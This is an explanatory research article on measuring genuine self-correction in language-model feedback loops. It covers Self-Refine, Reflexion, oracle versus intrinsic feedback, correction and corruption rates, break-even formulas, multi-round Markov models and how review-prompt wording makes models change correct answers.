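# Measuring genuine self-correction in language-model feedback loops, and what a no-change option does

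## What is a revise-after-feedback loop, and what counts as genuine self-correction?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Its first answer is often wrong or incomplete, so a user or a script commonly shows the model that answer with a comment or a request to review it, then uses the second version instead. This procedure, run once or many times, is a feedback loop. When the second version is better, people tend to conclude that the model corrected itself.

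A second version may be better because the model corrected itself, but there are other possible reasons. The model might have got the question right on any second try. The request to review might also have revealed that the first answer was wrong, or included an instruction missing from the original question. Measuring self-correction mostly means telling these cases apart.

### One loop on an arithmetic problem

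*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) includes complete transcripts of several loops on grade-school word problems. In one, the model has to work out how much Christina spends on gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't show up, and each bag costs $2.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, gave the first answer. It subtracted the quarter of the guests who would stay home, which left 12, and then multiplied by 0.75, which subtracted the absentees a second time. The result was 9 bags and $18.

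The model then received a fixed feedback prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and wrote a critique of its own working. It then received another prompt to improve the answer based on those problems. Its revised answer was 12 bags at $2 each, or $24, which is correct.

Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. Huang and colleagues capped theirs at two rounds of review. Other designs stop when the model's output indicates that nothing needs fixing, or when the answer passes an outside check.

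The critique in this transcript lists the assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest as the mistake, but the problem states that figure, and the critique leaves out the double counting. The new calculation happens to drop one of the two discounts anyway, so the final answer is correct even though the critique misidentified the error.

In another transcript, the same prompts turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated the cost over 30 days as $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it multiplied the daily cost by 15 instead of 30 and got $37.50. In a third transcript, about flocks of sheep, the model apologized for a mistake, then repeated the same steps and reached the same correct total of 260.

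Score the three problems together and the loop achieved nothing: two right answers out of three before it, two out of three after. (The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the proportions carry no weight.)

### Where the feedback comes from

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes three roles in a loop: a model that answers, a critic that comments, and a refiner that rewrites. GPT-3.5 filled all three in the gift-bag example. Huang and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the same model revises its answer without new outside information, intrinsic self-correction.

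Oracle feedback uses the correct answer, even if only to reveal whether the first answer was wrong. It is easy to overlook because the answer key need not appear in any prompt. In some experiments, the stopping rule relied on the key. A script compared each answer with the key and asked for a review only if the two differed. Under that rule, the model reviews only the gift-bag answer from the three problems above, because its yogurt and sheep answers are already right. It corrects the gift-bag answer, which raises the score to three out of three, although the model is no better at spotting mistakes than it was before.

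Feedback can also come from outside tools and people, such as a compiler's error message, a search result, or a colleague's comment. These give the model information it lacked, and unlike an answer key, they are available in ordinary use. This kind of feedback is sometimes hard to separate from intrinsic revision. For example, when a model writes and runs its own tests for a piece of code, it produces the tests itself, but the results come from executing the program.

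Inside a loop, the earlier answer and the feedback become part of the next prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so a model that fixes an answer after a comment has not learned in the way it does during training. The correction does not carry over to a new conversation unless someone has saved it as text. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction and distinguish it from training-time correction, in which developers use feedback to update the weights. Developers can combine the two by training a model to be better at revising and then running it in a loop with its weights frozen.

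### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from 2023 gave the practice its best-known forms. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model, *M*, with three prompts and no training. For a task *x* the loop runs:

```
first answer:   y_0     = M(p_generate, x)
feedback:       fb_t    = M(p_feedback, x, y_t)
revision:       y_(t+1) = M(p_refine, x, y_0, fb_0, ..., y_t, fb_t)
```

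The prompt for each revision includes all the earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

Across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to speeding up code, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. But on mathematics, three OpenAI models gained only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions, which was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When they used the correct answers to choose which solutions to send back for revision, GPT-3.5 repaired some of its errors and rose from 64.1% to 68.9%.

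In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a loop for agents, models that take a series of actions toward a goal. An evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, the system stores it in a memory of up to three entries, and the agent tries again with the reflections in its prompt. Shinn and colleagues describe this as reinforcement "not by updating weights". Their agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

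The evaluator differed by task, which matters for interpreting the results. For the household tasks, it could be a simple rule, such as flagging an agent that repeats one action without effect. For code, it was a set of up to six tests that the model had written. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it was a comparison with the correct answer, so the HotPotQA results rest on oracle feedback.

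A smaller experiment in the same paper used 50 hard programming problems in Rust. A single attempt solved 60% of them, and the full Reflexion loop solved 68%. With the tests removed, so that the model reflected on its code without running anything, the loop solved 52%. That is only four problems fewer than a single attempt, which is weak evidence, but Shinn and colleagues offer a useful explanation: without tests, the agent could not tell that its code already worked, so it could not stop early and made harmful edits.

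Both designs still appear in recent papers. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the ways to get better answers by using more computation while the model is answering, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a new agent with a Reflexion loop and the same three-entry memory.

### The dispute, and why the two sides talked past each other

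Huang and colleagues reran loops of this kind on arithmetic, common-sense and Wikipedia questions without the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. After two rounds, every model they tested was less accurate on every benchmark they gave it. GPT-4, for instance, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the arithmetic. They attributed this to models being unable to judge properly whether their own reasoning is correct.

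Huang and colleagues also criticized the initial prompt in a Self-Refine task that asked for text using 20 to 30 given words. Only the feedback prompt made clear that all the words had to appear. When they put this requirement in the initial prompt, the first answers were better than the earlier revised ones, and revision made these new answers worse.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, went through this literature and found that many papers had not settled which question they were asking. They separate three, each with its own requirements:

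| Question | What the first answer must be | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its answer using only its own abilities? | Its best effort, from the same model and information | Revised answer with first answer |
| Can it improve its answer with outside information? | Its best effort, using that information too where possible | Revised answer with first answer |
| Is the final answer better than other methods would give? | Anything | Final answer with strong alternatives at similar cost |

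Kamoi and colleagues think an experiment that relies on the answer key addresses none of these questions, because nobody has the key in real use. This excludes Reflexion's HotPotQA result, but not its results on games and code, where the feedback came from an environment or an interpreter. Self-Refine did address the question in the top row, but it often started from a weak first answer. The most striking case Kamoi and colleagues found is the dialogue task, where the opening prompt listed "not interesting" and "not very engaging" among the desired traits of a reply. The feedback prompt then scored replies on how interesting and engaging they were. GPT-4 made its largest gain on this task, from 25.4% to 74.6%, and some of that gain probably came only from undoing the effect of the opening prompt.

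The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models can improve their answers on general tasks through prompting alone. Revision did work when models had reliable outside feedback, had been trained on large amounts of correction data, or were given tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time.

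The survey mainly covers work up to May 2024, and models have changed a lot since. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found large gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Results on other tasks were less consistent. They did not compare revision with sampling several answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain a fresh attempt would have produced. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 models with downloadable weights and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. These results contradict both the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves and the assumption that a second pass is safe.

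### Four tests for genuine self-correction

A change in the text is poor evidence of self-correction. The review of the sheep problem contained an apology and new working but corrected nothing. A model that rewrites nearly everything is responding to the request for a rewrite. Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

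A higher score is better evidence, but it doesn't establish the cause. The loop may have used the answer key to exempt right answers from review, or the feedback prompt may have stated the task properly when the first prompt had not. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found a less obvious cause. Many benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text, and the program marks a reply wrong if it can't find a readable answer. If the first reply was cut off before it reached an answer and the second was not, the score can go up even if the reasoning is the same. In a small check on two very large models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but problems where the program could read both answers contributed nothing to the net gain.

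A working definition therefore has to ask for more. A loop shows genuine self-correction to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The revision turns wrong answers into right ones.
2. It does so more often than another attempt at the same question would.
3. The change depends on the particular error, or on the content of the feedback.
4. The loop leaves right answers alone.

The gift-bag transcript passes the test of turning a wrong answer into a right one, but a single transcript cannot establish much more than that. Using even this test to rank models requires care, because models make different errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on a set of maths problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. That may be so, but the DeepSeek model got 94% of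 500 problems right, so its rate is based on only about 30 errors, of which it fixed about five.

Revisions are compared with another attempt because models answer with some randomness. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 40% of the time. If it is asked again after a wrong answer, without seeing that answer or any feedback, it will still "fix" the error 40% of the time. The review can be credited with an improvement only if a review prompt leads the model to fix errors more often than that.

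The revision in the gift-bag loop may not have depended on the error or the feedback, since the critique named the wrong mistake. The critique may have helped indirectly, or any prompt to start over might have worked as well. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the feedback and see whether the revision changes with it. When the feedback comes from a tool or a person, this test also distinguishes a model that uses the information from one that only tries again because it was told it failed.

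Average scores hide a model's failure to leave right answers alone more than they hide its failure to meet the other requirements. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on grade-school maths by revising every answer, but it spoiled 44 of the 230 answers it had right at the start (19.1%). The revisions were still worthwhile because the model started with such a low score. If a model started at 90%, the same rate of damage would lower its score by about 17 points, more than the 10 points it could gain by correcting every error.

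## How should changes between the first and the revised answer be counted?

The damage to Llama-3.1-8B's right answers does not show in its 25.5-point gain. Finding it takes a record of what happened to each question, and there are only four possibilities. These are the counts from that run, which Zhang made on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school maths problems:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
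|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| **Wrong at first** | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| **Total** | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision (381 of 1,089, or 35.0%). The corruption rate, *g*, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision (44 of 230, or 19.1%). The different denominators matter because dividing the 44 corrupted answers by all 1,319 problems gives 3.3%, which looks harmless only because so few answers were right initially.

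The net change in accuracy follows from these rates and the initial accuracy, *p*. A share 1 − *p* of the answers start out wrong, and revision fixes a fraction *c* of them. A share *p* start out right, and revision spoils a fraction *g* of them. So:

```
net change = (1 - p)c - pg
```

For Llama-3.1-8B, corrections add 28.9 points and corruptions remove 3.3, which matches the 25.5-point gain apart from rounding. For any set of paired results, the gain always equals the points added by corrections minus the points removed by corruptions, however the model produced those results.

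*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) spells out the conditions the pairing has to meet. The same questions must appear before and after, and the same pass-or-fail rule must apply to both answers. The rule doesn't require a single correct answer; for code, it can be passing a set of tests. Both marks must also be for the answer itself. If a model only judges its earlier answer "correct" or "incorrect", no answer has changed, and comparing its verdicts with the truth measures false alarms and missed errors. Zhang counts replies with no readable answer as wrong, so repaired formatting can also count as a correction there.

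### When revision raises accuracy

Revision helps when (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *pg*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

```
c > g × p/(1 - p)
```

The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of right answers for each wrong one at the start. It is 3 when the initial accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. To raise accuracy, a loop that spoils 2% of right answers therefore has to fix more than 6% of the errors if the model starts at 75%, and more than 38% if it starts at 95%. If the loop spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers (about 5.3%), the model that starts at 95% loses accuracy even if the loop fixes every error.

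In Zhang's study, each of 29 models answered a question, then received it again with its own answer and an instruction to check it, but no tools, search results or answer key. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. All the models started between 77% and 92% on BoolQ, which left them many right answers to lose, but this can't fully explain the more frequent declines there, because most models also started above 80% on Corr2Cause.

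Four of the settings, with the correction rate each one needed to break even:

| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Corruption rate | Correction rate needed | Correction rate achieved | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 4.0% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
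| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 45.6% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than the smaller model did, but it still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one.

A small net change can conceal a lot of movement. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216, which looks like almost nothing happened, but it had fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. (A split that even is also what one would expect from chance, so the four-problem loss means little.)

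For a given correction rate, a model with higher initial accuracy needs a lower corruption rate to break even. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng arrive at the same break-even condition and test it on seven models, including recent proprietary ones. The models that avoided losses had corruption rates below 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary is specific to the models and tasks in that experiment, but it is plausible because a model with 95% initial accuracy and a 0.5% corruption rate must correct 9.5% of its wrong answers to break even.

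### What before-and-after totals leave open

Many papers report only the two accuracies. Huang and colleagues' GSM8K results mostly take this form:

| Model | Problems | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,319 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 200 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 200 | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
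| Llama-2-70B | 200 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

One round of intrinsic self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers to 183, so corruptions outnumbered corrections by eight. Reitich points out that, because only nine answers were wrong to begin with, the published totals fit anything from 0 corrections and 8 corruptions to 9 corrections and 17 corruptions. GPT-4 could therefore have fixed none of its errors or all of them.

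The corruption rate is less certain when more of the first answers are wrong. Llama-2 dropped from 124 right answers to 87 in one round. By the same subtraction, it changed between 37 and 113 answers from right to wrong, a corruption rate of 30% to 91%.

The oracle result is different because Huang and colleagues used the answer key to exempt right answers from revision. No right answer could be corrupted, so the whole gain comes from corrections. GPT-4's rise from 191 to 195 right answers therefore means that it corrected four of its nine errors. GPT-3.5's rise from 75.9% to 84.3% works out to 111 corrections out of 318 errors, or 35%.

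GPT-4 made four corrections in the oracle run, but it may not have made the same number in the intrinsic run, so we can't conclude that it spoiled twelve answers there. The oracle procedure allowed up to two rounds, and the researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of how answers changed, but it covers only the results after two rounds, so it doesn't show what happened in the first.

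### Confidence level, critique score and a single combined score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use the same two quantities under other names. Their confidence level is the share of right answers that stay right after revision, or 1 − *g*, and their critique score is the correction rate, *c*. For tasks with free-form answers, they sampled each question ten times for models with downloadable weights and three times for the others, so their figures average over a model's randomness.

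They also wanted one number for ranking models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after revision, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It would be odd to call GPT-4 Turbo the better self-corrector just because its final accuracy was higher. Their relative self-correction score (RSS) instead measures where the final accuracy lies between a worst and a best case that depend on the initial accuracy.

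To get those limits, Yang and colleagues assume that a model does no better than its average on questions it has just got wrong, and no worse than its average on questions it has just got right. In symbols, *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *g*. The worst case is then that the model fixes nothing and keeps only a fraction *p* of its right answers, which leaves it with an accuracy of *p*². In the best case, it keeps every right answer and fixes a fraction *p* of the errors, which gives 2*p* − *p*². So:

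```
RSS = (accuracy after revision - p²) / (2p - 2p²)
```

A score of 0.5 means no net change. Llama3-8B gets 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.38, which is the ranking one would want.

However, the formula uses only the accuracy before and after revision, so it has the same problem as before-and-after totals. On BoolQ, Llama3-70B corrected about half of its wrong answers and made 15% of its right answers wrong. On HumanEval, Deepseek-7B-Chat corrected 0.6% of its wrong answers and made 0.3% of its right answers wrong. Despite these very different rates, both score about 0.50.

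Results can also fall outside the assumed limits. GPT-4 Turbo started at 85.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and kept only 81.7% of its right answers. Zhang's Llama-3.1-8B run violated the limits by more, with a correction rate of 35.0% and an initial accuracy of only 17.4%. Its RSS would be about 1.39, though the scale is supposed to end at 1.

That figure is a reason to doubt the run. A model that solves a sixth of the problems on its first attempt and then repairs a third of its failures was probably not doing its best at first. The older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Some of the 1,089 initial "errors" may therefore come from the first prompt, the answer format or a length limit. The 95% interval for the gain, 22.9 to 28.4 points, does not account for this, since it reflects only chance variation in the counts.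 Zhang could check matched item-by-item records for only two of the 82 settings, and this was not one of them. The four cells are calculated correctly, but it would be a mistake to read the 25.5 points as a measure of how well the model can find flaws in its reasoning.

### Repeated rounds

A loop can run more than once. Suppose *c* and *g* stay the same in every round, and the chance that an answer changes depends only on whether it is currently right or wrong. Mathematicians call such a process a two-state Markov chain. The accuracy after the next round is:

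```
p_next = p(1 - g) + (1 - p)c = c + (1 - c - g)p
```

Accuracy stops changing when `p_next` equals `p`, and solving for that point gives the long-run accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *g*). Each round multiplies the remaining distance from it by 1 − *c* − *g*. After *t* rounds:

```
L   = c/(c + g)
p_t = L + (1 - c - g)^t × (p_0 - L)
```

The starting accuracy `p_0` affects how accuracy changes from round to round, but not the long-run accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *g*). This is also the break-even point, so revision helps a model that starts below it and hurts one that starts above it.

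With the rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K, Llama3-8B has a long-run accuracy of 84.4%, and the formula predicts that its accuracy will rise from 71.0% to 78.1%, then 81.5%, then 83.0%. GPT-4 Turbo starts at 93.6%, above its long-run accuracy of 88.2%, so each further round is predicted to lower its accuracy. Even if all its initial answers were correct, its accuracy would still be predicted to fall towards 88.2%.

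In a follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this model of the process on eight language models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in a single round, computed the curve, and found that it lay close to the actual curve over five rounds. They also planted initial answers so that Llama3-8B's starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged on the same value each time. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a longer comparison on a set of maths questions. After ten turns, the simulated and actual accuracies differed by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

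Long-run accuracy is above 50% only if *c* is larger than *g*. According to *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), a loop that fails this condition may still be of some use. If several independent loops run on the same hard problem, the wrong ones tend to end on different answers while the right ones agree, so a vote can pick the right answer even when most loops are wrong.

Oracle feedback sets *g* to zero, so long-run accuracy becomes 100% for any correction rate above zero. Even a model that starts at 50% accuracy and fixes only 10% of its errors per round reaches 94% after 20 rounds. Most of that gain comes from using the answer key, which keeps any right answer the model happens to produce from being changed later.

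All of this assumes that the rates stay constant, but they probably won't, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 have an 80% chance of repair in each round and 50 have no chance, and that right answers never become wrong. The first round fixes 40, for a correction rate of 40%. That leaves 60 wrong answers, of which only 10 are fixable, so the second round fixes 8 and the rate falls to 13%. The formula predicts 64 repairs after two rounds, but there are only 48.

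In Li's repeated loop, DeepSeek fixed 6 of its 30 errors in the first round and made almost no progress in the next two. A constant rate of 20% would have led to about 15 repairs over the three rounds. Yang and colleagues, however, found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over several rounds. This may be because their loop also turned some right answers wrong, which would keep adding easy questions to the pool of errors, whereas only wrong answers entered Li's loop.

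The prompt also affects what the next change can depend on. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer. In a loop like Self-Refine, the prompt contains every earlier draft and comment, so the next change can depend on more than whether the current answer is right. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and describes them as a deliberate simplification. It seems right to treat them that way, using them to forecast a few rounds of one fixed procedure and checking them before relying on them beyond that.

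### Chains of different steps

Many systems chain different steps instead of repeating one. If step 1 has rates *c*₁ and *g*₁, and step 2 has *c*₂ and *g*₂, one might hope to calculate the whole chain's correction rate. A wrong answer can end up right if step 1 fixes it and step 2 leaves it alone, or if step 1 fails and step 2 fixes it.

```
c_chain = c_1(1 - g_2) + (1 - c_1)c_2
```

This is valid if step 2 is as likely to make a newly repaired answer wrong as one that was right all along. But a question that needed a repair is probably harder than average, so step 2 might be more likely to get it wrong.

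Reitich tested the assumption with three small open models. Mistral first answered each problem alone, then solved it again with a worked solution from Llama 3.2 in its prompt. Finally, Qwen 2.5 checked the second answers and replaced those it judged wrong. The test used three separately generated samples of 600 problems, each with 500 arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and 100 pairs of linear equations.

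On the 500 arithmetic problems in one sample, the middle step alone fixed 263 of Mistral's 327 errors and made 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's solutions fixed 32 of Llama's 81 errors but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, lowering Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%.

Reitich then compared the transition probabilities calculated from the chain with those observed between the first and last answers. When both came from the same sample, the average gaps were small, between 0.023 and 0.059, although the largest gap in any one group of problems was 0.131. The gaps were larger, from 0.10 to 0.17, when Reitich used rates from two samples to predict the third. Much of that may be noise from small groups, since the gaps shrank to between 0.02 and 0.03 when Reitich weighted the initially right and initially wrong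 problems by number.

The type of problem mattered more. For one held-out sample, predictions from a single set of rates missed the final accuracy by 12 points on the linear equations and 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced those errors to 2 and 6 points. So recording only whether the intermediate answer was right leaves out information that affects the next step, and anyone building a chain should measure its accuracy from end to end before relying on rates multiplied across its steps.

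(Checking only the overall final accuracy would have missed all this. If the rates for both steps come from the same problems as the final score, they reproduce that score by construction.)

### Why two models' correction rates are hard to compare

A model's correction rate is an average over its own errors, so it depends on which problems the model gets wrong. Suppose a test has 25 problems. On 20 of them, any model that errs has a 50% chance of fixing the error on review, and on the other five the chance is 10%. A weak model that gets all 25 wrong would fix 10.5 on average, a rate of 42%. A strong model that gets only the five hardest wrong would fix 0.5 on average, a rate of 10%. The weak model appears about four times as good at correction, even though both models have the same chance of fixing any given error.

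This could account for DeepSeek's low correction rate in Li's experiment, where Claude 3 Haiku, another less accurate model, fixed 29% of its errors. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and Claude had recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, so the labels are doubtful. The difference in correction rates may not be real either, because DeepSeek made so few errors that the 95% interval for its rate runs from 6% to 35%, which contains the rates of both GPT-3.5 and Claude. This problem is hard to avoid with accurate models, which make few errors from which to estimate a correction rate.

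Even a reliable comparison of correction rates would not show which model should revise its answers, because revision can also spoil right answers. Li retested only wrong answers, so the study did not measure corruption rates. Under the break-even condition, GPT-3.5 would have gained from revision if it spoiled fewer than 13.6% of its right answers. For DeepSeek, which started at 94% accuracy, the limit was about 1.1%.

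Corruption rates have the same weakness in reverse. A weak model's right answers are mostly to easy questions, where it is less likely to replace them with wrong ones, while a strong model's include some that it only just got right. Changing the mix of questions can shift the rates even for a single model. Reitich predicted results at individual levels of problem complexity with an average error of 7.1 points when using one pair of rates throughout, and 3.8 points when using separate rates for each level.

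A fairer comparison would test both models on the same errors. One option is to count only the questions that both got wrong, but two strong models may share very few. Another is to give both models the same set of wrong answers. This provides a larger sample but no longer tests self-correction, since at least one model is reviewing answers it didn't write. Comparing two prompts for the same model is easier, because the experimenter can keep the first answers fixed and vary only the request for revision, as Zhang did in a separate experiment on BoolQ.

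## Why do models change answers that were already right?

Rewording the request for revision can raise a model's corruption rate from about 1% to 16%, even when the first answers are the same. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) found this with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. When asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". It was then told to find problems with its answer, and its response noted that snakes also live in forests but still gave "field" as the right option. The next prompt began "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer", and GPT-3.5 switched to "tropical forest".

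### Three routes to a forced revision

One reason, as the snake question shows, is that the prompt presupposes a fault. A model that follows the instruction has to name a problem and then change its answer to address it.

The output format can also lead a model to change an answer that was already right. In a multiple-choice test, a model can always keep its answer by repeating the same letter. A loop that asks for a rewritten essay and saves whatever comes back offers no equivalent option, because returning the draft unchanged looks like a failure to do the task.

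Third, a model trained mostly on examples in which a request for revision is followed by a changed answer may learn to change its answer even when the prompt is neutral and the format lets it repeat the original.

Strictly, a revision is forced only if the model has no accepted way to keep its answer. Most of the experiments on wording pressure the model to revise but still let it keep its answer. GPT-3.5 kept 82% of its answers when told to find problems. In another of Liu and colleagues' transcripts, a model looked for problems in a salary calculation, reported none and kept its correct total of $57,500.

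### What the wording changes

Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts, with randomness at its lowest setting. The first was the "find problems" set that Huang and colleagues had used. The second asked "Do you think the question and answer pair above is correct?" and told the model to locate any faulty logic. The third asked the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer". The second and third sets were milder, and both ended by asking the model to answer the original question, without mentioning improvement.

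GPT-3.5 started with 927 right answers and 294 wrong ones on CommonsenseQA:

| Prompt set | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | 149 | 32 | 43 | 66.3% |
| Correct or incorrect? | 57 | 16 | 39 | 72.6% |
| Verify | 11 | 12 | 17 | 76.0% |

The "find problems" prompts produced more corrections than the "verify" prompts, but they also led GPT-3.5 to change more right answers. The share of answers changed rose by 14.9 percentage points for right answers and 15.6 points for wrong ones, so the model became more likely to change its answers but no better at choosing which ones to change. Because there were three right answers for every wrong one, this was bound to lower its accuracy.

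Results for the other models varied. With the "find problems" wording, average accuracy across benchmarks fell from 89.1% to 80.5% for GPT-4 and from 73.8% to 62.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 55.2% to 56.0%. The "verify" prompts raised the average for all four models, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that models can correct themselves when the wording is fair. The evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence that biased wording lowers accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the "verify" prompts led to a net gain of only one correct answer out of 1,221 for GPT-3.5.

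Yang and colleagues tried three requests on Llama3-8B. The rates below are averages over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions). The net changes are calculated from the rates for each benchmark.

| Request | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Net change, GSM8K (points) | Net change, BoolQ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think your answer is likely to be correct", then a request to refine it | 96.2% | 14.6% | +4.9 | +0.9 |
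| The question again | 90.9% | 29.3% | +7.1 | +2.5 |
| "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." | 67.8% | 48.7% | −1.9 | −4.8 |

The last of these, which Yang and colleagues call a critique prompt, doesn't mention a problem or ask for an improvement, but Llama3-8B still changed about a third of its right answers in response to it. Removing phrases like "find problems" is therefore not enough to make a request neutral.

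Zhang's matched test on BoolQ covered more models. It tested 11 of them with five instructions, ranging from "hard stay" (keep the answer unless the passage explicitly contradicts it) to "hard switch" (move away from the answer if the reasoning has any plausible weakness). All five lowered mean accuracy, the neutral instruction least. Stronger instructions to switch added more corruptions than corrections.

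Oddly, the two "stay" instructions did worse than the neutral one. This may be partly because the neutral instruction also told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for the five averages, so the order of the milder instructions could be partly noise. The test also used only BoolQ, where high initial accuracy makes any revision hard to justify.

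### When a critical prompt still pays

Under the break-even rule, with Yang and colleagues' average rates, a harsher request such as "Are you sure?" gives higher accuracy than leaving the answers alone if the initial accuracy is below 0.487/(0.487 + 0.322), or about 60%.

But the realistic alternative is often a milder request. Compared with simply asking the question again, "Are you sure?" adds 19.4 points to the correction rate and 23.1 points to the corruption rate. For the extra corrections to outnumber the extra corruptions:

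```
(1 - p) × 19.4 > p × 23.1
p < 0.46
```

So the harsher request pays only if the model gets fewer than about 46% of the questions right at first. Llama3-8B started above 60% on all three benchmarks. (The threshold is rough, because a model with lower accuracy would probably have different correction and corruption rates.)

A critical prompt can also help at higher accuracy if the extra changes fall mainly on wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the "find problems" prompts on GSM8K, the model changed 15% of its wrong answers but only 0.9% of its right ones, for 17 corrections and 9 corruptions. The "verify" prompts produced 4 corrections and no corruptions, so the critical prompts came out ahead by four questions, a small margin on 1,319 problems. The contrast with CommonsenseQA fits a difference between the tasks. A correct calculation usually gives the same result when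 the model redoes it, whereas the model can nearly always argue for another option in a common-sense question.

### Answers that keep changing

A second "Are you sure?" might restore a right answer that the first one overturned. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Zhang of the five-instruction test, repeated the request for ten rounds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. The team set sampling randomness to its minimum, so chance can't explain much of the switching. With only two possible answers, frequent switching is what you'd expect if the model treats each request as a rejection of its latest answer.

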